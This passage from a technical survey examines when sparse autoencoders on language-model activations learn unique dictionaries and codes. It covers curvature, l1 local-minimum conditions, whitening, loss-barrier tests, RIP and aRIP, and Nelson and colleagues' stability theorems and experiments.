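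Finally, curvature misses part of the effect of non-negative codes. In the earlier population, two features fire only together, on 0.5% of inputs, with exponential coefficients. If their atoms are orthogonal, turning atom 1 away from atom 2 doesn't increase the loss. Turning it towards atom 2 by an angle $\phi$ increases the loss by about $0.005\,\phi^3$, because inputs with $z_2 < z_1\tan\phi$ would need a negative coefficient, which a ReLU encoder can't produce. The second derivative of this increase is zero at $\phi = 0$, so the Hessian doesn't distinguish between the two directions. If the coefficients never came close to zero, small turns in either direction would leave the loss unchanged.

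### Activations along a single line

Activations that lie along a single direction provide a test, because the complete set of solutions is easy to describe. In many language models, a few entries of the activation become extremely large on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along one direction, the first principal component. They isolate this component by considering activations $x = a v$, where $v$ is a fixed unit vector and the number $a$ varies. For at least three dimensions, at least four atoms and $k \ge 2$, they prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct these activations exactly. The active atoms of one such SAE can all be nearly orthogonal to those of another.

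For positive $a$, the construction needs only two atoms. Choose a unit vector $u$ orthogonal to $v$ and an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, and set

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\,v \pm \sin\theta\,u, \qquad z_+ = z_- = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}.$$

The components along $u$ cancel and the sum is $a v$. Any other $\theta$, or any other $u$, works equally well.

The refitted curvature is zero in exactly the directions this freedom allows. In 768 dimensions, two unit-length atoms can move in $2 \times 767 = 1534$ directions. Their coefficients are always equal, so a joint move has zero curvature if the changes in the two atoms cancel outside the plane of $d_+$ and $d_-$. This gives 766 flat directions. Each atom can also turn within the plane, which adds two more, for a total of 768. Counting the degrees of freedom of the exact solutions gives the same number. The first atom can point anywhere, which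 gives 767, and the second must lie in the plane of the first atom and $v$, which gives one more.

The fixed-code Hessian already shows 766 of these directions, because equal coefficients make $M$ singular. This example is therefore a weak test of refitting but a good test of how we use the blocks. If we hold the other atom fixed, each atom has full curvature in 766 directions and is flat in only one, so we would miss most of the freedom if we examined the atoms one at a time.

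The same activations also have a solution with a single active atom, $v$ itself. With its support fixed, this atom has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to $v$. There is also a continuum of other exact solutions, but they all use a second feature, so the fixed-support calculation does not detect them. High curvature at one solution therefore does not show that the solution is unique. The two-atom codes have larger coefficients, which sum to $a/\cos\theta$ instead of $a$, but a TopK loss does not penalize coefficient size.

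Such solutions can mislead someone who judges features by removing them. At $\theta = 80°$, removing one of the two atoms causes a squared error of $8.3a^2$, while removing both causes only $a^2$, because the remaining atom's component along $u$ is no longer cancelled when only one is removed. Delisle and Tan measured this cancellation in trained SAEs by summing the squared lengths of the contributions outside the principal component and dividing by the squared length of their sum. The ratio ranged from 1.9 to 457 for groups of features aligned with the component, and from 0.89 to 0.99 for random groups of the same size.

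Separate training runs also disagree on features partly aligned with the principal component, as the theorem leads us to expect. Each model had 38 to 106 such features, and at most 2.6% of them had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 47–66% of features across the whole dictionary. When a model had a feature closely aligned with the component, that feature reappeared in every run.

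In one experiment, alternatives that the idealised theorem treats as equally good were not interchangeable inside a dictionary that had already finished training. Delisle and Tan took a broader group of features aligned with the component and retrained only that group from 40 random starting points across eight models. No restart came within 1% of the reconstruction error that the original group reached with the same number of training steps. The rest of each dictionary may have adapted to the original group, or 5,000 steps may have been too few to train a new group. Real activations also vary in other directions, so these features help to reconstruct more than one line.

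## The sparsity penalty, local minima and rival solutions

An $\ell_1$ penalty can distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. For example, activations along a single line can be reconstructed from two unit-length atoms on opposite sides of the line, each at an angle $\theta$ to it. For an activation of length $a$, the two coefficients add up to $a/\cos\theta$, so the penalty is smallest at $\theta = 0$, when both atoms lie along the line.

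Delisle and Tan tested a sparsity penalty on GPT-2 by adding $0.3\,\|z\|_1$ to the TopK loss. Among the 50 features whose removal harms the model's predictions most, the share with a counterpart in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the reconstruction error outside the principal component changed by less than 1%. It is less clear why the penalty has this effect. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, though it should have fallen if the penalty simply replaced them with fully aligned ones. The share of partly aligned features that had a counterpart also rose, from 3% to 72%.

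Reproducible features can still be wrong. In a synthetic benchmark by Tang and colleagues, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest learned direction was 0.98 for a TopK SAE but only 0.21 for a ReLU SAE. A badly chosen penalty strength might explain part of that gap.

### Kinks and curvature

Take two orthogonal atoms in the plane, and let every activation be one of them times a coefficient of 1 or $-1$. If we rotate both atoms by a small angle $\phi$ and still reconstruct exactly, the $\ell_1$ norm of every code changes from 1 to

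$$|\cos\phi| + |\sin\phi| \approx 1 + |\phi|.$$

The loss has a kink at $\phi = 0$, with slope $-1$ on the left and $+1$ on the right. It therefore rises at a positive rate in both directions, and this first-order condition makes the point a local minimum. The second derivative doesn't exist there, so a Hessian test is meaningless. Software that sets the slope of $|t|$ to 0 at $t = 0$ returns a second derivative of $-1$, which wrongly indicates a maximum. A finite-difference estimate with step $h$ returns about $2/h$, which is 200 for $h = 0.01$ and 2,000 for $h = 0.001$.

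Kinks also change the sampling error. Suppose a finite sample adds a small term $c\,\phi$ to the loss. The minimum of $\tfrac12\phi^2$ then moves to $-c$, but the minimum of $|\phi|$ stays at 0 as long as $|c| < 1$, so the sandwich covariance, which gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, does not apply at the kink.

In a real SAE the kink is rounded off, because training accepts some reconstruction error in return for a smaller penalty. In the same example, let the loss be half the squared error plus $\lambda\|z\|_1$. For angles below about $\lambda$, the second coefficient stays at zero and the loss rises by about $\tfrac12(1-\lambda)\phi^2$. At larger angles, the loss rises by only about $\lambda$ per radian. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the Hessian is 0.99, so we would predict a rise of 0.005 at $\phi = 0.1$ (about 6 degrees), but the actual rise is 0.0009. The Hessian is correct at the minimum,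 but at this angle it overstates the rise more than fivefold, which makes the atoms look better determined than they are.

Because the $\ell_1$ penalty has no curvature, it also leaves codes poorly determined when two active atoms nearly coincide. If they coincide exactly, every way of splitting a coefficient between them has the same $\ell_1$ norm. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, add a squared penalty, which only the even split minimizes. This makes the code unique, but both features fire when one would be enough.

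### When the true dictionary is a local minimum

Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of $l_1$-minimization Dictionary Learning*, worked out when the first-order condition holds for a complete dictionary, one with as many atoms as dimensions. Such a dictionary has an inverse, so the only code that reconstructs $x$ exactly is $D^{-1}x$, and the criterion to minimize is $\mathbb{E}\|D^{-1}x\|_1$ over dictionaries with unit-length atoms. They assume that the activations are noiseless, that the coefficients are independent Gaussians, and that every set of $k$ of the $m$ features is equally likely to fire. They call the true dictionary "locally identifiable" if it is a local minimum of this criterion.

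One of their examples has a single pair of atoms with cosine $\mu > 0$, while all other pairs are orthogonal. We can derive its condition by turning atom 1 slightly away from atom 2. Let $d_1'$ be $d_1 - t\,d_2$ rescaled to unit length. For small $t$,

$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 \approx (1 - t\mu)\,z_1 d_1' + (z_2 + t z_1)\,d_2.$$

The first coefficient shrinks, which saves $t\mu|z_1|$. The second changes by $t z_1$. If feature 2 was off, this costs $t|z_1|$. If it was on, the change raises and lowers the norm equally often and averages out. The move therefore raises the loss only if $\mu$ is smaller than the probability that feature 2 is off when feature 1 fires:

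$$\mu < 1 - \frac{k-1}{m-1}.$$

With ten atoms and $k = 4$, the limit is 0.67.

The general condition compares the same saving and cost over all combined moves. Let $c_j$ be the vector of the $m-1$ cosines between atom $j$ and the other atoms. The true dictionary is a local minimum if

$$\max_j \|c_j\|_{(k)}^{*} < 1 - \frac{k-1}{m-1}.$$

Here $\|w\|_{(k)}$ is the sum of the lengths of all $k$-entry subvectors of $w$, divided by $\binom{m-2}{k-1}$. The star marks the dual norm, the largest value of $w^\top c_j$ over all $w$ with $\|w\|_{(k)} \le 1$. If the left side is larger than the right, the true dictionary is not a local minimum, so the condition is necessary except possibly when the two sides are equal.

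When all cosines equal $\mu$, the dual norm is $\sqrt{k}\,|\mu|$, which puts the boundary at $\mu = 0.15$ for $m = 768$ and $k = 40$. Any other complete dictionary of this size also meets the condition if all its cosines are below 0.15 in absolute value. In simulations that used ten atoms and started at the true dictionary, errors appeared close to the predicted boundary.

Gribonval and Schnass published a sufficient condition in 2010 for features that fire independently with probability $p$. As Wu and Yu restate it, the Euclidean length of $c_j$ must be below $1 - p$. This length includes all $m-1$ cosines however sparse the codes are, so the condition is much stricter. With 768 atoms, 40 of them active on average, each cosine would have to be below 0.034 if they were all equal.

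Overcomplete dictionaries have no inverse, so evaluating the criterion requires a separate search for the code with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. Wu and Yu report that Geng and co-authors extended the local result to this case, but only for $k$ up to the order of $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is now the largest absolute cosine between two dictionary vectors. For complete dictionaries the order is $1/\mu^2$, and Wu and Yu conjecture that this also holds for overcomplete ones. Among 4,096 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.033, so $1/\mu$ is at most 31, while $1/\mu^2$ could exceed 900. These figures omit the constants, but the difference matters for SAEs because a typical $k$ of 40 lies between them.

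Non-negative codes change the condition again. Let $q = (k-1)/(m-1)$ be the probability that a given second feature fires when the first does. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019) show in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in $\ell_1$-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* that, with equal cosines, the true dictionary is a local minimum whenever $2q - 1 < \mu < 1$. Turning two atoms apart no longer lowers the penalty, because it always increases the second coefficient. Turning them towards each other lowers it if the features fire together often enough, which for orthogonal atoms means more than half the time. "Animal" fires every time "dog" does, so turning the "dog" atom towards "animal" lowers the penalty immediately, and training ends with the merged atom.

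### Conditions on any optimal dictionary

All of these results assume that a particular process generates the codes. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) drops that assumption. He assumes only that a dictionary and its non-negative codes are a local minimum of the reconstruction error plus an $\ell_1$ penalty, and examines what follows.

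For each feature $l$ that is sometimes off, let $\tilde z_l = z_l/\bar z_l - 1$, where $\bar z_l$ is the mean of its coefficient $z_l$. This equals $-1$ when the feature is off. At an optimum, the vector of negated cosines between atom $j$ and every atom must lie in the convex hull of the vectors $\tilde z$ from all inputs on which feature $j$ is off, so it must be a weighted average of those vectors. For a single pair, $-\cos(d_j, d_l)$ must therefore lie between the smallest and largest values of $\tilde z_l$ while $j$ is off.

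Suppose 80% of tokens are not animals, 10% are animals other than dogs, and 10% are dogs, and that a dictionary has orthogonal atoms for "animal" and "dog". Whenever "animal" is off, "dog" is off too, so $\tilde z_{\text{dog}}$ is $-1$ on all of those tokens. The negated cosine between the atoms is 0, which is outside this range of a single value, so the dictionary is not optimal. In the merged dictionary, the "dog" atom has a cosine of 0.71 with the "animal" atom and fires without it. While "animal" is off, $\tilde z_{\text{dog}}$ now ranges from $-1$ to 9, which includes the negated cosine of $-0.71$.

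Under the $\ell_1$ penalty, an optimal solution has no child features, meaning features that fire only when another feature does, even if the network uses them. Independent sparse features satisfy this condition, as do mutually exclusive categories with orthogonal atoms.

We can check the condition on a trained SAE without ground truth. Dorrell reports that real SAEs pass on their training dataset and fail increasingly often on more distant ones. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for optimality, and the merged dictionary also passes. A failure on the training data could mean that training stopped early or, because the analysis leaves out the encoder, that the encoder cannot produce the optimal codes.

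Dorrell also shows that the optimisation problem has no inferior local minima when the dictionary is very wide. With $N$ inputs and at least $N(N+1)/2$ atoms (5,050 atoms for 100 inputs), one can rewrite the problem as a convex one. But in the wide limit, the solution gives every direction in the data its own atom, so the dictionary hardly summarises anything.

### A sharp minimum with an equally good rival

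Wang and colleagues call a minimum sharp if the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from it, as it does at a kink. The true dictionary can be a sharp minimum without being the global one, as their counterexample with two orthogonal atoms shows. Each feature fires independently with probability 0.67. The coefficients are Gaussian with variance 101, and their covariance is 99 or $-99$ with equal probability. When both features fire, the activation therefore lies close to one of two diagonals, so a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees can represent it with one large coefficient and one small one.

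The expected $\ell_1$ norm is 10.75 for the true dictionary and 10.59 for the rotated one. If we lower the firing probability to about 0.647, both norms are 10.37. Rotating one dictionary into the other raises the loss to about 11.02 along the way. The loss still rises in every direction from the true dictionary, so a test that only checks nearby dictionaries could not find the rival 45 degrees away.

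The rival differs from the true dictionary in that its coefficients are almost never exactly zero when a feature fires, so its minimum is smooth. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, only the true dictionary can be a sharp minimum, apart from changes in order and sign. Sharpness would therefore be a test of correctness that needs no ground truth. They propose checking for it by adding a small linear term to the loss and seeing whether the minimum moves.

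The theorem's assumptions are a serious obstacle to applying it to SAEs. It requires a complete dictionary and exact reconstruction, and it excludes features that fire only when another feature does. Allowing reconstruction error also smooths out the kinks that the test relies on.

### Convex in each half

Encoders add their own local minima. Tang and colleagues classify encoders by their activation pattern, which lists the true features that make each learned feature fire. As long as the pattern stays the same, their approximate loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. This structure, which they call piecewise biconvex, doesn't make the loss convex in both together. For example, with one encoder weight $e$ and one decoder weight $w$, the loss $(1 - we)^2$ equals 1 at $w = e = 0$. Changing either weight alone has no effect, but raising both slightly lowers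 the loss.

A partial minimum is a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. Tang and colleagues consider patterns that divide the true features among the learned ones, with at least one learned feature receiving two or more. They prove that a partial minimum with positive loss exists for every achievable pattern of this kind. With ten orthogonal true features and a ReLU encoder with at least ten learned features, all 115,974 such patterns are achievable.

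Training updates the encoder and decoder together, so partial minima are a weaker obstacle than this number suggests. In the two-feature example from Tang and colleagues, one atom lies halfway between two orthogonal features and the other never fires. If we turn the first atom and its encoder row together towards one of the features, the loss stays at 1 throughout. Once the first atom matches that feature, the second can learn the other, and the loss can fall to 0. Gradient descent may never find this path, though, because the gradient is zero on the flat stretch where the run is stuck.

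Restarting idle features is a practical remedy. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3.1 8B and found that reinitialising features that never fire lowered the final loss. The ordinary run had therefore stopped at a worse solution than was possible.

### Whitening the activations

Whitening multiplies the centred activations by $C^{-1/2}$, where $C$ is their covariance, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. If the dictionary is complete and the codes are uncorrelated, the whitened atoms $C^{-1/2}d_j$ are orthogonal. All cosines are then zero, so by Wu and Yu's condition the true dictionary is a local minimum for every $k < m$. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.7 and each feature fires independently with probability $p = 0.4$. The cosine exceeds the limit of $1 - p = 0.6$, so training on the raw activations would move away from the true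 dictionary. On the whitened activations, the true dictionary is a local minimum. Whitening therefore changes which dictionary the penalty selects, even though it adds no data.

The argument fails if features tend to fire together, since their codes are then correlated. In the overcomplete case there are too many atoms for all of them to be orthogonal.

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) mapped the landscape for two atoms in two dimensions by evaluating about a million pairs of angles. On the raw data, the sparsest dictionaries were not the ones closest to the truth. After whitening, they were, and a smooth basin replaced several local optima. Sarawatula and Klindt did not measure the conditioning for real activations.

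On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, they compared whitened and ordinary training on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
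| Selective effect of removing features | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The last two measures did not change significantly for TopK SAEs. Whitening therefore helped most where the loss contains an $\ell_1$ penalty, as the theory would suggest, but these scores measure usefulness, and none compares separate runs. Whitening can also worsen reconstruction much more than it did here. On Qwen-2.5-7B, where one direction dominates, Delisle and Tan found that whitening cut the error outside that direction by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its value without whitening.

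### Telling a tie from a failed run

If two runs produce different dictionaries and one has a clearly higher loss, the optimiser failed on that run, and better training may fix it. If the losses are equal, better training will not help, because the data and the criterion do not determine which dictionary is right.

We should compare the two dictionaries on the same held-out inputs and at the same sparsity, using the training loss, including any penalty. We can then take the difference in loss on each input and compute the standard error of the average difference, grouping tokens by document.

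An average over all inputs can hide a failure on a rare feature. Suppose one dictionary lacks a feature that fires with coefficient 1 on one input in 100,000, and this raises its average loss by 0.00001. If other differences in loss between the dictionaries have a standard deviation of 0.2 per input, the standard error on ten million independent inputs is 0.00006, too large to detect the gap. On the 100 inputs where the feature fires, the difference in loss is 1 and the standard error is 0.02. We should therefore repeat the comparison on the inputs where each disputed feature fires.

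Delisle and Tan report a case where the losses differ. They initialized one atom along the principal component in ten GPT-2 runs. The share of top features with a counterpart in another run rose from 5.5% to 68%, but the median unexplained variance outside the component also rose, from 0.149 to 0.165. Choosing the runs with the lower loss would discard the more reproducible features.

If the losses are tied, the next step is to trace the loss between the two solutions. We first reorder the features of one SAE to match the other, moving encoder rows, offsets and atoms together, and then interpolate between the two sets of parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual measure, the loss barrier:

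$$\max_{0 \le t \le 1} L\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big).$$

For an SAE, we should rescale the atoms to unit length at every step. It also helps to compute a second curve using the best codes for each intermediate dictionary, because a barrier that appears only in the first curve may come from the encoder.

| Held-out losses | Loss along the path | Interpretation |
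|---|---|---|
| Different | Any | One run found a worse solution |
| Equal | Level | A flat direction connects the dictionaries |
| Equal | Rises in between | Possibly separate minima |
| Equal | Falls below both ends | Neither dictionary is the best available |

The two-atom solutions for activations along a line are an example of the level case. If two of them have the same $\theta$ but different directions $u$, every dictionary on the path between them also reconstructs exactly. By contrast, the tied dictionaries in Wang and colleagues' counterexample are separate minima, with a barrier of about 0.65 between them.

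A rise in loss along the straight path is not conclusive, because a curved path may avoid it. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), researchers first connected separately trained networks by constructing low-loss paths, and only later asked whether straight paths would work after matching. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found that matching removed the barrier between wide networks but not between narrow ones. This suggests that the narrow networks had reached different solutions, though poor matching could also leave a barrier. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), the loss along one path dips below its value at both ends, which the barrier formula alone would not reveal. These studies concern ordinary networks, and an SAE may have many features with no counterpart to interpolate towards.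 For those, we can transplant the disputed group from one dictionary into the other, retrain briefly, and compare the losses again.

Two tied dictionaries may also both be poor, as Plascencia's fits were. Restarting the disputed features and training further can reveal this, because any restart that reaches a lower held-out loss than both dictionaries shows that neither was a good fit.

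## Whether a known dictionary fixes the codes

Two training runs can learn the same atoms and still give the same input different codes. Someone who labels features by the inputs that activate them would then label the same atoms differently. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) distinguishes identifying the code, given a known dictionary, from identifying the dictionary. If the dictionary's spark is greater than $2k$, an activation has at most one exact $k$-sparse code. But SAEs reconstruct with some error, so we also need to know how far apart two nearly exact codes for the same activation can be.

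### The restricted isometry property

A dictionary has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order $s$ with constant $\delta < 1$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|_2^2 \le \|Dv\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta)\|v\|_2^2$$

for every vector $v$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. Suppose two $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ each reconstruct $x$ with an error of length at most $\varepsilon$. Then $D(z - z')$ has length at most $2\varepsilon$, and RIP of order $2k$ gives

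$$\|z - z'\|_2 \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

If reconstruction is exact, the codes are equal. Otherwise the bound may be too loose to help. The TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of unit length, so a typical error has length 0.41. Even with $\delta = 0$, two codes could differ by 0.81 and still satisfy the bound, although the codes are only about 0.9 long.

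To check the property for a set $S$ of $2k$ atoms, we form the Gram matrix $D_S^\top D_S$, whose entries are the cosines between the atoms, and test whether all its eigenvalues lie between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. A computer can do this almost instantly for one set of 80 atoms, but, as with the spark, there are far too many sets to check them all.

There is probably no efficient way to compute or test $\delta$ for a general dictionary. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) proves that computing the smallest valid $\delta$ is NP-hard, and *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proves the same for testing a given $\delta$. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Weed, 2017) shows that even approximating the smallest valid $\delta$ to within some constant accuracy is NP-hard.

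One sufficient test takes little compute, but it is too weak for SAEs of this size. The eigenvalues for $s$ atoms differ from 1 by at most $(s-1)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.033, so for 80 atoms this bound is at least 2.6, which doesn't rule out a zero eigenvalue. The test can't succeed for any $k$ above 15.

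*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) finds that the cosines between atoms in standard SAEs peak sharply at zero, so typical pairs are nearly orthogonal. However, a few very similar atoms are enough to violate RIP, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that language models probably make some such atoms unavoidable because their features are correlated. It also describes work that fine-tunes the language model together with its SAE while pushing the atoms towards orthogonality. This can make the codes unique, but only for the modified model.

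### Checking only the supports that occur

Nelson and colleagues replace RIP with a condition that considers only the supports an SAE produces. A dictionary satisfies approximate RIP (aRIP) at level $\delta$ if, for almost every pair of independent inputs with supports $S_1$ and $S_2$, the inequality above holds for every vector whose non-zero entries lie in $S_1 \cup S_2$. This adds a margin to Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker spark condition, which also considers only pairs of supports that occur.

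The restriction is reasonable if atoms that fire together are less similar than atoms in general. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports this pattern in MP-SAE, whose encoder picks atoms one at a time to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. The atoms in its dictionaries were more similar to each other than those in standard SAEs, but the atoms it selected for any one input were dissimilar.

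However, aRIP alone does not determine the codes, because the encoder determines which supports occur. The earlier example with atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $k = 2$ shows this when every activation lies along one of the three atoms. One encoder always uses the matching atom. Another never uses the third atom and instead represents $(1,1)$ as the sum of the first two. Both reconstruct exactly and satisfy aRIP on their own supports, with $\delta = 0.71$ and $\delta = 0$ respectively, but their codes differ for activations along the third atom. Ruling out such cases requires further assumptions, such as that every atom fires.

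### A dictionary that leaves the codes open

Without a condition of this kind, the codes can be ambiguous however well the SAE reconstructs. The impossibility theorem of Nelson and colleagues makes this precise. For any $k$ from 2 up to the smaller of $d$ and $m - 2$, there is a dictionary $D$ with unit-length atoms such that:

- for every continuous encoder that produces $k$-sparse codes and reconstructs with error at most $\varepsilon$, another continuous encoder does so too, with the same $D$ and the same $\varepsilon$;
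- if any reconstruction has a component in one particular plane, the two encoders use different supports on at least one input.

For $k = 2$ the construction needs four atoms in a plane: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, and the vectors $(1,\kappa)$ and $(\kappa,1)$ rescaled to unit length, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Either the first two atoms or the last two can represent any point in the plane. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the activation $(1,1)$ has coefficients $(1,1)$ on the first pair and $(0.75, 0.75)$ on the second. For larger $k$, the proof adds $k-2$ more directions and places all remaining atoms in the same $k$-dimensional subspace.

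The theorem establishes only that such a dictionary exists. A dictionary with a spark above $2k$ never allows two exact $k$-sparse codes for the same input. Nelson and colleagues write in their abstract that they show theoretically that SAEs are highly unstable, but this theorem establishes much less.

The example is also far from a trained SAE. With $k = 40$, all 4,096 atoms would lie in a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768 dimensions, and the SAE could reconstruct only activations close to that subspace. The alternative encoder's codes meet the sparsity limit, but they use the same 40 atoms for every input. The encoder may also need negative coefficients, which a ReLU encoder can't produce. For example, writing $(1,0)$ with the second pair requires coefficients of 1.49 and $-0.75$.

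### When two SAEs must nearly agree

The second theorem of Nelson and colleagues gives conditions under which two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and nearly the same codes. Both SAEs have $m$ atoms of unit length and meet these assumptions:

- Both satisfy aRIP at some level $\delta < 1$.
- Each feature is the only common member of two observed supports, and any two features appear in two supports that don't overlap.
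- On each observed support, the coefficients spread over a region of positive volume in $k$ dimensions.
- Activations have bounded length, and each code is the least-squares solution on its support.
- The reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every input, where $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold that depends on the other quantities.

The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's argument with four atoms. Some $k$ varied activations share a support in the first SAE and also share a support in the second, so the $k$-dimensional subspaces spanned by these two supports must nearly coincide. Two supports in the first SAE that share only feature $i$ span subspaces that meet only in the line through $d_i$. Their counterparts in the second SAE must then share exactly one atom, which lies close to that line. Once the atoms of the two SAEs are matched, aRIP limits how much the codes can differ.

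After matching atoms and choosing signs, the distance between corresponding atoms is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{4\sqrt k}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

The number $\zeta$ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by the $k$ varied codes, so it is small when those codes are nearly linearly dependent. The bound on the codes also shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. With the other quantities fixed, both bounds reach zero only when the reconstruction error does, and improving $\delta$ cannot replace better reconstruction.

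Current SAEs have errors too large for the theorem to apply. In the best case, $\delta = 0$, the threshold on $\varepsilon$ is $\zeta/(24\sqrt k)$, or $\zeta/152$ for $k = 40$. If the activations have unit length and we ignore the offset, $\zeta$ can't exceed 1, so the squared error would have to be below 0.00004 on every input. The average squared errors reported for real activations range from 0.148 to 0.237. The value of $\zeta$ that the proof guarantees is also far smaller than 1; for $k = 40$ it is less than $10^{-31}$. The theorem therefore describes a limit and gives no usable error bar for a trained SAE.

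Nelson and colleagues corrected the proof after publication. While formalising it in the Lean proof assistant, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak, because the $k$ codes must share a support in both SAEs, not only in the first. The revised assumption, listed above, implies that they do. They have proved this implication on paper but not in Lean. The Lean proof also shows that the least-squares assumption and the non-overlapping supports are unnecessary.

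The requirement that two supports isolate each feature is harder to drop, and the parent–child pairs that Peng and colleagues identified violate it. The theorem is also only about agreement, and Nelson and colleagues state that they cannot claim to recover a true data-generating process.

### What the measured average can certify

To measure aRIP, Nelson and colleagues average the squared deviations of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the Gram matrix from 1:

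$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i (\lambda_i - 1)^2 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos^2(d_i, d_j).$$

For 80 atoms, $R$ is 79 times the mean squared cosine between them. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a mean squared cosine of $1/768$, which gives $R = 0.103$. On synthetic data with random atoms, the trained dictionaries scored between 0.098 and 0.106, close to chance. On real activations, they scored between 0.114 and 0.183.

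The aRIP condition concerns the most extreme eigenvalue, and an average can hide it. Suppose 80 atoms point to the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. Every pair has a cosine of $-1/79$, so the atoms look almost orthogonal, but they add up to exactly zero. One eigenvalue is 0 and the other 79 are $80/79$, so

$$R = \frac{1}{80}\left(1 + 79 \times \frac{1}{79^2}\right) = \frac{1}{79} \approx 0.013.$$

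This is the lowest possible value for a dependent set. The scores on real activations are 9 to 14 times as high, so every set measured could contain an exact dependency. Two identical atoms among 78 orthogonal ones would contribute only 0.025.

A score below $1/79$ (about 0.013) would prove that a set of 80 atoms is independent, but such a low score is unlikely with a dictionary of this size. The mean squared cosine over all pairs of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions is at least 0.00106, so the average score for randomly chosen sets of 80 is at least 0.084.

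The reported figure also averages over inputs, and it doesn't use pairs of observed supports. For each input, Nelson and colleagues take the 80 atoms with the largest encoder outputs, of which the SAE keeps 40. They argue that the other 40 are the atoms most likely to interfere with the active ones. Including them makes sense for a training penalty, but the resulting sets of 80 may never occur as unions of two supports.

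We could test the condition more directly by sampling pairs of inputs and computing the smallest eigenvalue for each union of supports. This eigenvalue would be about 0.46 for 80 random directions. Sampling can reveal a dependent pair but can't show that none exists. If one pair in a million is dependent, a million samples would miss all such pairs 37% of the time.

### Agreement between trained SAEs

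Nelson and colleagues compared four SAEs, each with 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$:

- TopK, the usual baseline.
- AbsTopK, which keeps the 40 coefficients largest in absolute value, so that coefficients can be negative.
- iSAE ("identifiable SAE"), which adds $R$ to the AbsTopK loss with weight 0.1.
- iSAE-ME, which also replaces the one-pass encoder with five repetitions of $z \leftarrow \mathrm{AbsTopK}(Az + W_e(x-b))$, where $A$ is a learned matrix that lets features suppress each other.

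They trained several copies of each from different seeds on synthetic data, Pythia-160M activations from 512 million tokens, and image patches from the vision model DINOv2. They then matched atoms one to one and calculated the average absolute cosine between matched atoms, along with two measures of how closely the codes agreed. The first, support overlap, is the number of features in both supports divided by the number in at least one. For $k = 40$, an overlap of 0.40 means that the two codes share about 23 features. The second, code error, is the length of the difference between the codes divided by their mean length.

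They also discarded the encoders and computed new codes with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). This algorithm repeatedly adds the atom that best fits the remaining error, then refits all coefficients by least squares. They call OMP an oracle, although its greedy choices may not produce the best code.

| Data and SAE | Squared error | Atom cosine | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, OMP | Code error, encoder | Code error, OMP |
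|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.882 | 0.786 |
| Synthetic: AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.557 | 0.176 |
| Synthetic: iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.558 | 0.177 |
| Synthetic: iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Pythia: TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| Pythia: AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.212 | 0.292 |
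| Pythia: iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.256 | 0.273 |
| Pythia: iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.297 | 0.316 |
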